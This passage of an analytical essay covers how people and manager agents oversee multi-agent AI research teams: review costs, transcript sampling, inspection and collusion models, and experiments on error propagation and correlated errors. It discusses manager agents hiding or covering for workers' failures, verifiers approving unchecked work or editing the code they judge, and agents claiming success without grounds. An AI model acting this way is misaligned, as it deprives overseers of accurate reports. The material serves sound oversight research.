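Reading the 20 worker reports is much harder to justify if the only aim is to save agent time. Suppose each report takes an hour to check, 5% of the results are wrong, and the reviewer again catches 70% of the errors. Each worker has already spent its 25 hours before the review, so the review can only save later work that would build on a wrong result. If each uncaught error wastes another 25 agent-hours, or $550, reading all 20 reports costs $3,000 and saves an expected $385. If the manager has already caught 80% of the errors, the saving falls to $77. False alarms could cancel even the larger saving, since a reviewer who wrongly sends back 5% of the sound results causes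 about $520 of repeated work.

Whether the reports are worth reading therefore depends on what happens if somebody publishes or acts on a false final conclusion. If the manager catches 80% of errors, the chance that at least one survives is 18%. A person who catches 70% of the remaining errors cuts this to 6%. The reading costs $3,000 for a reduction of 12 percentage points, so it saves money on average if a false result would cost more than about $24,000.

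That threshold changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk before reading | Risk after reading | Reading pays if a false result costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager catches 80% of errors, person catches 70% of the rest | 18% | 6% | $24,000 |
| Person catches only 35% of the rest | 18% | 12% | $50,000 |
| Manager catches only 40% of errors | 46% | 17% | $10,000 |
| Only a quarter of errors would change the conclusion | 5% | 1.5% | $88,000 |

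The second row may be more realistic than the first, because the errors that got past the manager are likely to be harder to catch. The human reviewer also has to open some files during the hour, not just read the worker's summary.

The last row assumes that the reviewer doesn't know which errors matter. Suppose the conclusion rests on five of the subtasks, and the reviewer understands the final report's argument well enough to know which five. Reading only those reports cuts the reading by three-quarters, to a cost of $750, and brings the threshold back down to about $22,000.

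Reviewing the plan still lowers the risk more per hour than reading the reports. Assuming a flawed plan also produces a false conclusion, the chance of a false conclusion before any human check is 26%. Two hours spent on the plan lower it by about 6 points, and 20 hours spent on the reports lower it by about 11. Reading the reports also causes a longer delay. Twenty workers running in parallel would finish in 25 hours, but one person would then need two and a half working days to read what they wrote.

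### Actions that nobody can undo

For irreversible actions, *L* drops to zero the moment the agent acts, because a later check can't prevent the loss. Examples include deleting the only copy of a dataset, sending a confidential document outside the organisation and publishing a result. By contrast, an agent can redo a bad analysis for a few hundred dollars.

Having a person check irreversible actions can be worth the cost even when errors are rare. Suppose one irreversible action in 200 is a mistake, a reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes, and each review takes half an hour and costs $75. The check pays if a mistake would cost more than about $21,000, so it wouldn't be worth it for a routine file operation.

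Before the project starts, the overseer has to decide which actions need approval, because a worker agent that doesn't recognise an action as irreversible won't stop to request it. The tool's permissions should also enforce the approval requirement, so that it doesn't depend on how an agent words the assignment.

### What a sample of transcripts can find

An organisation that runs many projects can't read every transcript. If a fraction *f* of transcripts contain some fault and an auditor draws *n* of them at random from a very large collection, the chance of meeting at least one faulty transcript is

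1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of transcripts contain a fault, an auditor has to read 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty transcript. At an hour each, that reading would cost about $45,000. The necessary sample is roughly 3/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of transcripts with the fault. Smaller collections require somewhat less reading, about 260 transcripts in a collection of 1,000.

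Suppose that 24 of 1,000 transcripts are faulty, a rate of 2.4% taken from one of the research runs described later. A random sample of 100 has a 92% chance of containing at least one faulty transcript. If the reader misses half of the faults in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to 71%.

Random sampling is good at showing that a problem exists, since one fault is enough, but it is very bad at finding every case. The sample of 100 contains 2.4 faulty transcripts on average, and a reader who misses half finds 1.2 of the 24. To have a 95% chance of drawing all 24, the auditor would have to sample 998 of the 1,000. If a single fault could be disastrous, as with a leaked password, random sampling isn't an adequate safeguard.

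A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a reader finds no faults in 100 transcripts, the true fault rate could still be about 3%, or about 6% if the reader misses half of the faults. These are the highest rates that would give a clean sample at least 5% of the time.

This assumes that the auditor draws transcripts separately. Suppose the 1,000 transcripts come from 50 projects of 20 each, and the 24 faulty ones are all in two projects, perhaps because two managers worded their assignments badly. An auditor who reads five whole projects, also 100 transcripts, has only a 19% chance of picking at least one of the two bad projects. But reading whole projects makes it easier to follow a decision from start to finish, so an auditor may want to read some whole projects and draw other transcripts separately.

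Random sampling hardly helps within the single 20-subtask project. If one of the 20 transcripts is faulty, reading five at random finds it a quarter of the time at best. Choosing transcripts by importance or by warning signs, such as an unusual number of worker runs, is better there. But an auditor can infer little about the fault rate among the other transcripts from the rate among those chosen this way, so estimating how common a fault is still requires a random sample.

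### Inspection stations on production lines

Factories face a version of this problem when they decide where to inspect a product that passes through many workstations. *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) reviews about fifty years of research on that decision. The usual aim is to minimise the total cost of manufacturing, inspection, failures found inside the factory (rework and scrap), and failures found by customers. In the research project, the $550 of wasted agent time is an internal failure cost and the false published result is an external one. Reading the reports was worthwhile because of the external cost.

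In Shetwan and colleagues' model, the defective parts leaving a workstation are those the previous inspection missed plus those the workstation has just spoiled. Without an inspection, every defect moves on, and the factory spends more money processing a part it will eventually scrap. This favours inspecting early, or just before an expensive step. In assembly systems, where several lines join, defects from all the lines enter the product together and become harder to trace. An AI research team resembles an assembly system because the manager combines the workers' results into one report. A reviewer's last chance to easily tell which worker made an error is just before the results are combined.

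Whether an inspection is worthwhile depends on how likely a flaw is. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, analysed this for inspectors who make mistakes. They found that the best policy at each stage is usually to inspect in one range of flaw probabilities and not in another. In the simple rule above, the boundary is at *p* = (*R* + *W*)/(*cL*). If a worker's error would waste only $550 of agent time, a report is worth an hour's reading only if the overseer thinks it is at least 39% likely to be wrong. If the error would cost $100,000, the boundary drops to 0.2%. A report that is almost certainly wrong isn't worth reading either, because the manager can assign the subtask again.

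More than half of the models in the review by Shetwan and colleagues assume that inspectors make no mistakes. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) considers two kinds of fallible inspector: "predictable" ones, whose error rates are known and constant, and "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. The difference matters for a human reviewer who gets tired. Someone who catches 95% of errors on good days and 45% on bad ones leaves almost the same average risk in the 20-subtask project as someone who always catches 70%. But the risk is about 1% if the project is reviewed on a good day and 10% on a bad one, and the overseer may not know which day it was.

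Checks also draw on the same limited attention. Shetwan and colleagues note that long inspections strain capacity and may cause more inspection errors. A manager's twentieth approval request could therefore make the reviewer worse at the other nineteen, and the rule doesn't account for this if it is applied to each checkpoint separately.

Trying every layout to find the best one soon becomes impractical, because each extra workstation doubles the number of layouts. Ten workstations allow 1,024 layouts, 21 allow more than two million, and the 42 handoffs in the 20-subtask project would allow over four trillion. The search can be much shorter with a suitable model. In *Optimal allocation of inspection effort over a finite planning horizon*, Kogan and Raz let the planner choose among *M* kinds of inspection at each of *N* stages to minimise the sum of inspection costs and penalties for undetected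 defects. The number of steps in their algorithm grows in proportion to *NM*² + *N*². For an overseer, the kinds of inspection could be skimming a report, opening its files and rerunning its code.

Research teams lack the data such models need. A factory makes the same part thousands of times and can measure each workstation's defect rate, but twenty research subtasks may have twenty different error rates, none known in advance. Without this data, the advice to put checks early, before expensive steps and before results merge, is more reliable than any computed layout. Factory models also leave out the possibility that workers change their behaviour because of the inspection. A person might do this, and so might an AI agent that has learned to pursue a reward.

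### Rewards, team size and an AI supervisor

Economists study this with principal-agent models, in which a principal sets rewards for agents whose effort it can't observe directly. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applied one to a designer who chooses both the size of an AI team and its rewards. Each of *n* identical agents chooses an effort *e* at a cost of ½*ce*², and receives a fixed payment plus *b* for each unit of the team's measured output:

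*y* = *e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ + noise, where the noise has variance *G*(*n*)σ²

A higher σ² means that the work is harder to evaluate. *G* grows faster than the team does, so large teams are disproportionately hard to evaluate. The agents dislike variable payments, to a degree *r*, and the designer has to compensate them for the noise. If a unit of output is worth *q*, the best bonus for a team of fixed size is

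*b* = *q* / (1 + *rcG*(*n*)σ²)

so noisier measurement calls for weaker rewards. The result changes when the designer can also choose *n*. If *G*(*n*) = *An*^γ with γ greater than 1, the best choices are

*b* = *q*(γ − 1)/γ

*n* = [1/((γ − 1)*Arc*σ²)]^(1/γ)

The bonus does not depend on the noise σ², the risk aversion *r* or the effort cost *c*. When the work becomes harder to evaluate, the designer should shrink the team and keep the bonus the same. With γ = 2, doubling σ² reduces a team of 20 to 14, and the bonus stays at half the value of the output.

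Ray then adds an AI supervisor, which can spend resources *m* on monitoring to divide the variance of the noise by *m*. The supervisor's own reward depends on the same measured output, so it monitors to make that reward steadier. The workers' bonus still doesn't depend on the noise, but the team size becomes more sensitive to it: with γ = 2, doubling σ² now halves the team. The supervisor also monitors less, because it has fewer workers to monitor. In Ray's profit formula for γ = 2, a supervisor is worth having only if it allows a team more than twice as large. The supervisor in this model is therefore mainly a way to run a bigger team, which differs considerably from what a safety team would want from one. Ray also finds that putting the best supervisors over the best workers is efficient, although an overseer worried about errors might prefer to put them over the worst.

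Little of this carries over directly to current AI teams. A worker agent doesn't negotiate a bonus for a subtask. Its tendencies come mostly from training, which does use rewards, and from its instructions. Ray acknowledges that the model makes simplifying assumptions, including identical agents and purely economic motives, and the simulations plot the model's formulas without testing them on real agents. The most plausible lesson is that an organisation which can't evaluate its agents' work well should use fewer of them, but this depends on the assumption about *G*. If the noise from each worker were independent and of the same size, the variance would grow only in proportion to *n*. Under Ray's formulas, adding workers would then always raise profit, so there would be no best team size. Whether large AI teams are disproportionately hard to evaluate is an empirical question.

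Ray interprets risk aversion as a preference for safety and notes that, surprisingly, more of it leads to less monitoring. This result is a poor reason to cut monitoring, because the parameter *r* measures dislike of uneven payments and the model includes no harm that monitoring could prevent. The supervisor only makes the measurement clearer and never writes a report, so it has no opportunity to lie.

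### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied supervisors who write reports. In his example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer samples them, counts the faults and reports to the principal, who sees only that the pieces have arrived. The engineer can understate the count.

If the principal can observe every payment, it can pay the engineer a fixed wage, whatever the report contains. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the worker's pay can depend on the reported faults. But suppose the worker loses $100 for each reported fault and the engineer finds three. Hiding them is worth $300 to the worker, who can secretly share the gain with the engineer. Tirole shows that when the principal has no other evidence of quality, such side deals make the engineer's report worthless, and the principal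 would do better not to hire an engineer.

The side payment is rarely money. Tirole mentions workers who avoid causing trouble for a foreman who protects them, and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. Long relationships make these arrangements easier to sustain, so his remedies are to rotate supervisors, bring in independent auditors, inspect the work directly, and replace the supervisor's discretion with impersonal rules. Independent evidence of the outcome also helps, because the principal can tie the supervisor's reward to it.

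A manager agent is in the engineer's position because it sees the workers' output and writes the report that the person reads. It has no income to share, but it may not need a bribe to hide a worker's failure. It wrote the plan and must deliver a finished project, so the failure is also its own. Training that rewarded successful-looking reports would be like paying the engineer a bonus for reporting few faults. The equivalent of Tirole's fixed wage would be to reward a reviewing agent equally for accurate reviews, whether they pass or fail the work. Here too, checking accuracy requires evidence from outside the team.

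Rotation probably works less well with AI agents. Replacing a human foreman breaks up a relationship, but a new worker agent is often another copy of the same model, with the same tendencies as the one it replaced. A reviewer that runs on a different model and hasn't seen the manager's conversation is closer to an independent auditor. A person who reads the transcripts more closely resembles Tirole's principal who inspects the work directly. Fixed tool permissions serve as impersonal rules because the manager can't waive them.

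An overseer should also be careful about inferring collusion from a report that omits faults, because a manager with the same blind spots as its workers could omit those faults without any tendency to protect the workers. The overseer needs to know the cause, since a more capable reviewer might fix a blind spot but not a conflict of interest. The experiments in later sections bear on whether models cover for each other.

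Collusion can also happen before any inspection. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to supervisors who accept a side payment not to monitor. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. In an AI team, a record of which files the manager opened would let an auditor distinguish a manager that never opened the logs from one that opened them and misreported what it found.

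Even so, a principal need not avoid middle managers. Mookherjee (2006) surveyed this literature in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* and concluded that collusion typically widens the range of cases in which delegation does as well as any arrangement can, given what the principal can't see. Dealing with each subordinate directly is less advantageous if they will coordinate anyway.

### Adjusting delegation to the risk

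The checkpoints so far have been fixed points in a project. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes adjusting an agent's authority while the work is under way. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much authority a worker gets. At 0 it only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without any review. A neural network looks at the current state *s* and produces a weight λ(*s*) for safety. The system then chooses the delegation policy that minimises

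λ(*s*) × safety loss + (1 − λ(*s*)) × efficiency loss

averaged over states, subject to the condition that each decision is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The method is "bilevel" because one optimisation sets the weights and another, inside it, finds the best policy for those weights.

Sun gives δ = 0.05 as an example. With a 5% risk on each of 20 independent assignments, the chance of at least one failure is 64%, the same as with unreviewed workers. Limiting the risk of each decision can therefore still leave a large risk for the whole project.

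According to the first theorem, raising the safety weight never makes the policy less safe. One of its assumptions is that a higher weight never increases the safety loss at the best policy, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also moves from a lower average loss to greater safety in every state. This doesn't follow, because the average can improve while one state, possibly the dangerous one, gets worse.

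The second theorem guarantees that the inner optimisation converges quickly if the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and the set of safe policies is convex. Sun acknowledges that the loss may not be strongly convex for deep neural networks.

The third result divides responsibility along a chain of agents. Each agent's share is the authority it received minus what it passed on. If a principal gives the first worker α = 0.9, and that worker gives a second worker α = 0.8, the first worker's share is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Sun's lemma states that the workers' shares add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.9. The principal holds the other 0.1, so the lemma is true only if the principal keeps no authority. The theorem caps any one worker's share at 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99, and this cap rises towards 1 as the chain gets longer. The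 cap is weak because no worker's share can exceed the largest α in the chain, here 0.9. The shares measure who held authority, which may not be who made the mistake, so an auditor would still need the transcripts.

Even if these proofs were repaired, the guarantees would cover only the decision to delegate, not a worker that carries out a safe assignment unsafely. Sun also assumes that somebody has already specified which delegations are safe, and that the mix of tasks doesn't change. The paper reports no experiments yet, only a detailed plan to test the method on intensive-care records, share portfolios and students' exercise data.

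Partial authority also makes more sense for actions that can be blended. For example, a system can combine a worker's proposed share portfolio with a cautious one, 70% to 30%. An email can't be partly sent, so for an irreversible action of that kind, the useful part of the framework is its lowest setting, at which the worker makes a recommendation and a person decides.

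## Experiments on how errors travel through agent teams

Using the survival formula requires a value for *d*, the chance that a manager catches a given error, and the argument about shared blind spots depends on how often models fail together. Experiments give rough estimates of both, mostly from short tasks with known answers. The most quoted figures, the amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, measure neither quantity.

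### The factors of 17.2 and 4.4

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent: three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them
- centralised: a manager directs three workers for up to five rounds and cross-checks their outputs before combining them
- decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds
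- hybrid: a manager directs the workers, who can also message each other

The researchers tested these five arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. The benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line jobs. Every arrangement had the same total token budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

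Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. At the task level, it is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's failure rate. At the trace level, it is the extra computation that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from token counts in the agents' transcripts. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

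| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues themselves put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The decentralised team has the second-highest trace-level amplification but the best success rate, so the trace-level factor poorly predicts how often a team gets the answer wrong.

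Their regression is consistent with this. It predicts success from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. The coefficient for trace-level amplification is 0.014, with a *p*-value of 0.658, so data like these would be unsurprising if amplification had no effect. Higher amplification is associated with lower success on tasks that a single agent already does well (*p* = 0.022), but this interaction is not among the three terms that remain significant after correction for multiple testing.

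This isn't evidence that errors don't spread between agents. The researchers gave each arrangement a single value for each of five measures (amplification, overhead, message traffic, redundancy and efficiency) and applied those values to every model and benchmark. Five arrangements are too few to separate the effects of five measures. The data support the claim that teams with no cross-checking did worse on average, but not the use of 17.2 or 4.4 in a risk estimate.

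The breakdown by type of error is more useful to an overseer. Context omission, a common error in which an agent fails to use something established earlier, had a rate of 15.8–25.2% at baseline and 8.3% with a manager. Numerical drift, the build-up of rounding and unit mistakes, fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. Across the three kinds of team with some cross-checking, the rate of factual errors fell by 22.7%. This net figure is not an estimate of *d*, but it gives little support to the 80% assumed in the earlier examples. If the manager misses most numerical errors, it would be sensible for a person to check the numbers.

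Whether a manager helped depended on the task. On financial analysis, which splits naturally into filings, news and operations, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On Minecraft planning, they cut it from 56.8% to 28.2%. One manager there assigned one worker to look up a recipe that was available instantly and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, the change was −0.3%.

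In the web-research tests, a weak manager with strong workers did better than a strong manager with weak workers in all three model families, by 2 to 5 percentage points. These gaps are small for a sample of 100 questions. Reviewing may differ from managing. In a pilot described in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a team improved when the stronger model verified the weaker one's plan and got worse when the two swapped roles.

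Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, on web research. The centralised team beat the single agent with all three, by 3, 8 and 14 points. The independent team did worse than the single agent only with GPT-5.2. The regression had predicted that the hybrid team would be best with each model, but it was not the best with any of them.

### Planting an error and running the team twice

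In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a method called REPA to track whether a particular mistake travelled from one agent to the next, which a success rate can't show. They ran a team on a question and kept all the messages, then ran it again with the same settings and one planted error, such as a changed date. An observer model compared the two runs at every agent's input and output, and scored the difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual error, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

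From many such pairs, they fit two matrices for each agent:

*x*_in = *A* *f*

*x*_out = *M* *x*_in

Here *f* contains the planted difference and any differences in the messages from earlier agents, *A* describes how these enter the agent's input, and *M* describes how much of the input difference the agent passes on. To predict what reaches the final answer, REPA starts from the planted difference and works along the team, using each agent's predicted output as part of the next one's input. For example, if differences are measured on a single scale, and the first agent passes on 0.6 of a difference and the second passes on 0.5 of what it receives, a planted difference of 0.8 becomes 0.24. If an error can reach the final answer by several routes, the contributions add up.

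Yu and colleagues tested this on six team designs and three Qwen models, using questions that require combining facts from several documents. REPA's ranking of the test conditions, from least to most vulnerable, had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression straight from the planted difference to the final output, which ignores the agents in between. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the final difference, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore much more useful for finding out which design is more fragile than for estimating how fragile a design is.

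More important for oversight, the same experiments found that an error planted in material all agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The theory predicts the same asymmetry for errors in the manager's plan. On questions without a planted error, the largest of the three models was the most accurate in every design, but a shared error still lowered its teams' accuracy by 21 to 33 points. Shared material may therefore deserve the same early check as the plan.

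Yu and colleagues also used the fitted responses to decide where to intervene. In one experiment, they disabled some of the agents' functions, which cut accuracy to about 17%. Restoring the instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to about 31%, close to the intact team's 32%. In another, they gave retrieved evidence to one selected agent, which raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens. They measured that gain on clean questions against teams with no retrieval, so it doesn't show recovery from planted errors. Giving the same evidence to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens in total and was clearly better with only one of the three models.

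The evidence is narrow because all the models are from one family, the tasks are question answering, and the team structures were fixed in advance. Yu and colleagues also built a wider benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions in ten settings, where the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Blind scoring would have been better in the prediction experiments, because the observer that scored them received information about the planted error, though it was instructed not to use it as evidence.

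REPA's coefficients can't be negative, so in its predictions a larger difference at one agent never makes the next agent's difference smaller. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead estimate the risk that an answer is wrong, and allow for agents that correct a mistake or overrule a sender that was right. Their model, IE-Prop, reads a finished exchange between a sender and a receiver and estimates two effects on the receiver's risk of error: δ₀ if the sender was right and δ₁ if it was wrong. Since nobody knows which it was, the model weights the two by the sender's own estimated risk *r*_s:

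receiver's risk = σ(*b* + Σ[(1 − *r*_s)δ₀ + *r*_sδ₁])

The sum runs over all senders, *b* is the evidence from the receiver alone, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. Suppose *b* is −1.4, a 20% risk of error, and the receiver clearly copied its one sender, so that δ₀ = −0.6 and δ₁ = 1.8. If the sender was certainly right, the receiver's risk falls to 12%. If the sender was certainly wrong, the risk rises to 60%, and if it was equally likely to be right or wrong, the risk is 31%.

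The researchers measured how well such scores separate wrong final answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. IE-Prop improved on the established baseline by about 0.05 on average. In chains of agents, carrying the risk forward over several steps contributed about 0.03. But on medical questions with the smallest model, the scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.53. The models were tiny by current standards (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). The method also needs training transcripts in which somebody has marked every agent's answer right or wrong.

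### What goes wrong in failed runs

Experiments with planted errors show how mistakes spread. To find out which mistakes teams make on their own, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six expert annotators study transcripts from seven popular agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. The study produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. Annotators applied the labels consistently, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

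About 44% of the failures concerned system design, such as an agent disobeying its task specification (11.8%). Another 32% were misalignment between agents, such as drifting off the assigned task (7.4%) or failing to ask about something unclear (6.8%). The remaining 24% concerned verification, including approving wrong output (9.1%) and stopping too early (6.2%).

These are shares of labels, so better checking might prevent more than a quarter of failures. Nearly every mistake that reaches the final output has also got past any checks there were. The 0.8% share for withholding information is probably too low, because annotators can spot a bad message more easily than a missing one. *AppSci-Bench* found such omissions in about a tenth of its builds.

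The shares also depend on the frameworks studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Three of the failure modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

Newer models fail differently. IBM and UC Berkeley applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents handled IT incidents. Runs with Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes, and runs with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, averaged 5.3. Cemri, Pan and Stoica describe the Gemini failures as isolated at a single bottleneck and the GPT-OSS failures as a cascade, in which one early reasoning error sets off the rest. Some failure modes were benign, appearing in runs that still succeeded.

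The best predictor of a failed run was incorrect verification, where an agent declares success without good grounds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the rates for the same models:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

This works fairly well as a warning sign for Gemini-3-Flash, but for GPT-OSS-120B it would raise an alarm on half of the good runs. Using an AI judge to apply the labels would add another problem, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges given identical inputs disagree about why a run failed.

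In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a team of forecasting agents worked in sequence, and the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantive evidence. Each stage made the forecast look better supported than it was.

*TeamBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring *d* directly. It makes planning, execution and verification separate roles, and its verifiers approved 49.4% of the faulty submissions on which they gave a verdict. They gave no verdict in 942 other cases, and counting those as rejections lowers the approval rate to 22.3%. Some verifiers approved the work without inspecting the evidence, and others edited the code they were supposed to judge. In the earlier 20-subtask project, a manager that missed 49.4% of errors would leave a 39% chance of a flawed report, compared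 with 18% for a manager that caught 80%.

In *TeamBench*, the full team gained 15.7 points on the 20% of tasks where a lone agent scored lowest. On tasks where a lone agent already scored 90% or more, the verifiers' edits lowered the score by about 10 points. Kim and colleagues similarly found that using a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

### How often models make the same mistake

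*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, so that two accurate models don't look correlated just because both are right. On a question with three wrong options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. The study found that errors were substantially more correlated between more accurate models, between models from the same developer, and between models with the same base architecture.

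Goel and colleagues (2025) use a measure that also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the models' output probabilities. This line of work has found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Upgrading the manager and the workers together could therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder for the manager to see.

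In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A manager that merges worker reports by consensus could also discard correct answers, which is a reason to keep dissenting reports where an auditor can find them.

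*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three forecasts with that correlation cuts the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasts. Some of the correlation would appear with any forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong together, but the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

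Adding agents barely helped in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had small models estimate unknown quantities. Teams of 30 agents reduced the error by only 1% to 2% at the median, whereas independent and unbiased agents would have reduced it by 57% to 85%. The random variation between teammates was almost independent, but they tended to err in the same direction on a given question, and averaging couldn't remove that shared error.

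Mixing models helps somewhat. In those estimation tasks, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between different models. Models from the same family made no more similar errors than models from different families, which conflicts with the 2025 result. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) explains why mixing has limits. In its tests on the cooperative card game Hanabi, most of the joint failure came from cases that were hard for every model, and switching models doesn't make those cases easier. Difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if models failed independently.

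The correlation ρ in Banu's formula links a worker's errors to its reviewer's misses, and none of these figures measures it. The experiments compare models that answer the same question separately, whereas a manager reads the worker's answer before judging it. Seeing the answer first could help if checking an answer is easier than finding one, or it could hurt because models tend to conform to answers they have seen. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that the study of judges and similar mistakes lists this case as untested.

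### A better organisation, and work without an answer key

Copies of one model checked each other effectively on hard mathematics. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a field called Agent Management Science, which takes hypotheses from research on human organisations and tests them on agents. One such hypothesis is groupthink. Collaborating agents tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which the researchers call an idea basin, and then stick with it.

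Their remedy is an organisation that works in phases, exploring alternative ideas and having a team check each promising answer. On 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%) and the phased organisation solved 18 (78%), all with GPT-6.1 Sol. The ten-problem gap between the independent agents and the phased organisation is hard to attribute to chance, but the five-problem gap between the ordinary team and the phased organisation could easily be partly due to chance.

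The result is consistent with the work on correlated errors. A shared blind spot does the most damage where a reviewer can only form its own opinion, as with an estimate or a point of law. With a mathematical argument, a fresh copy of the same model can check each step and find one that fails. Research involves both kinds of work, so a team may catch errors in its derivations but miss errors in its judgement about which explanation is plausible.

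Lattimer and colleagues also ran the same ten agents as one group and as separate teams on a task called ProgramLab. Which structure worked better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 points. Along with the financial and Minecraft results, this suggests that an organisation can't rely on one structure for every project.

Scoring these teams required knowing the right answers. Most research questions have no known answer while the work is going on, so a team's success rate, its value of *d* and its correlated errors are all unknown. We can't be confident that the benchmark rates apply to such a team. The broader patterns are more likely to apply, namely that errors in shared material do more harm than errors in one worker's material and that unfounded claims of success are a bad sign.

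The paired-run method is the exception because it compares two runs, neither of which has to be correct. An overseer could copy a project, plant ten false figures in different workers' sources, and count how many the manager catches. If the manager caught eight, the estimate of *d* would be 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.97. The chance of a flawed report in the 20-subtask project would then be between 2% and 43%. Catching 40 out of 50 would narrow that to between 10% and 29%. The planted errors would also have to resemble the ones workers make, and a false figure is much easier to plant than a badly chosen control experiment.

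## Experiments on how agent teams judge and behave

Most of the experiments so far scored teams on questions with a right answer. Research also takes judgement, such as deciding how much rigour to give up for a better headline number, or whether to act on one worker's objection. Experiments from 2026 tested teams on such decisions, and capable models often decided worse as a group than a single copy of the same model did.

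### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten are consulting projects, each modelled on misconduct that a US federal agency punished, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. A client asks for a proposal, and a team of managers, specialists and interns discusses it by email over several rounds. One specialist, the communications director, writes the proposal. The single agent gets the same request and a list of the roles, and simulates the team's discussion on its own.

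The other two are programming tasks, and their team looks more like the research teams described earlier. A manager divides the specification into subtasks and assigns them to coding agents that share one codebase. Another coder has to approve each finished subtask, and the coders can communicate only through this approval step. In one task, the program picks 50 news articles that should attract many views but contain little misinformation. In the other, it decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a limited budget. In each task, the researchers set the targets so that no program could meet both goals.

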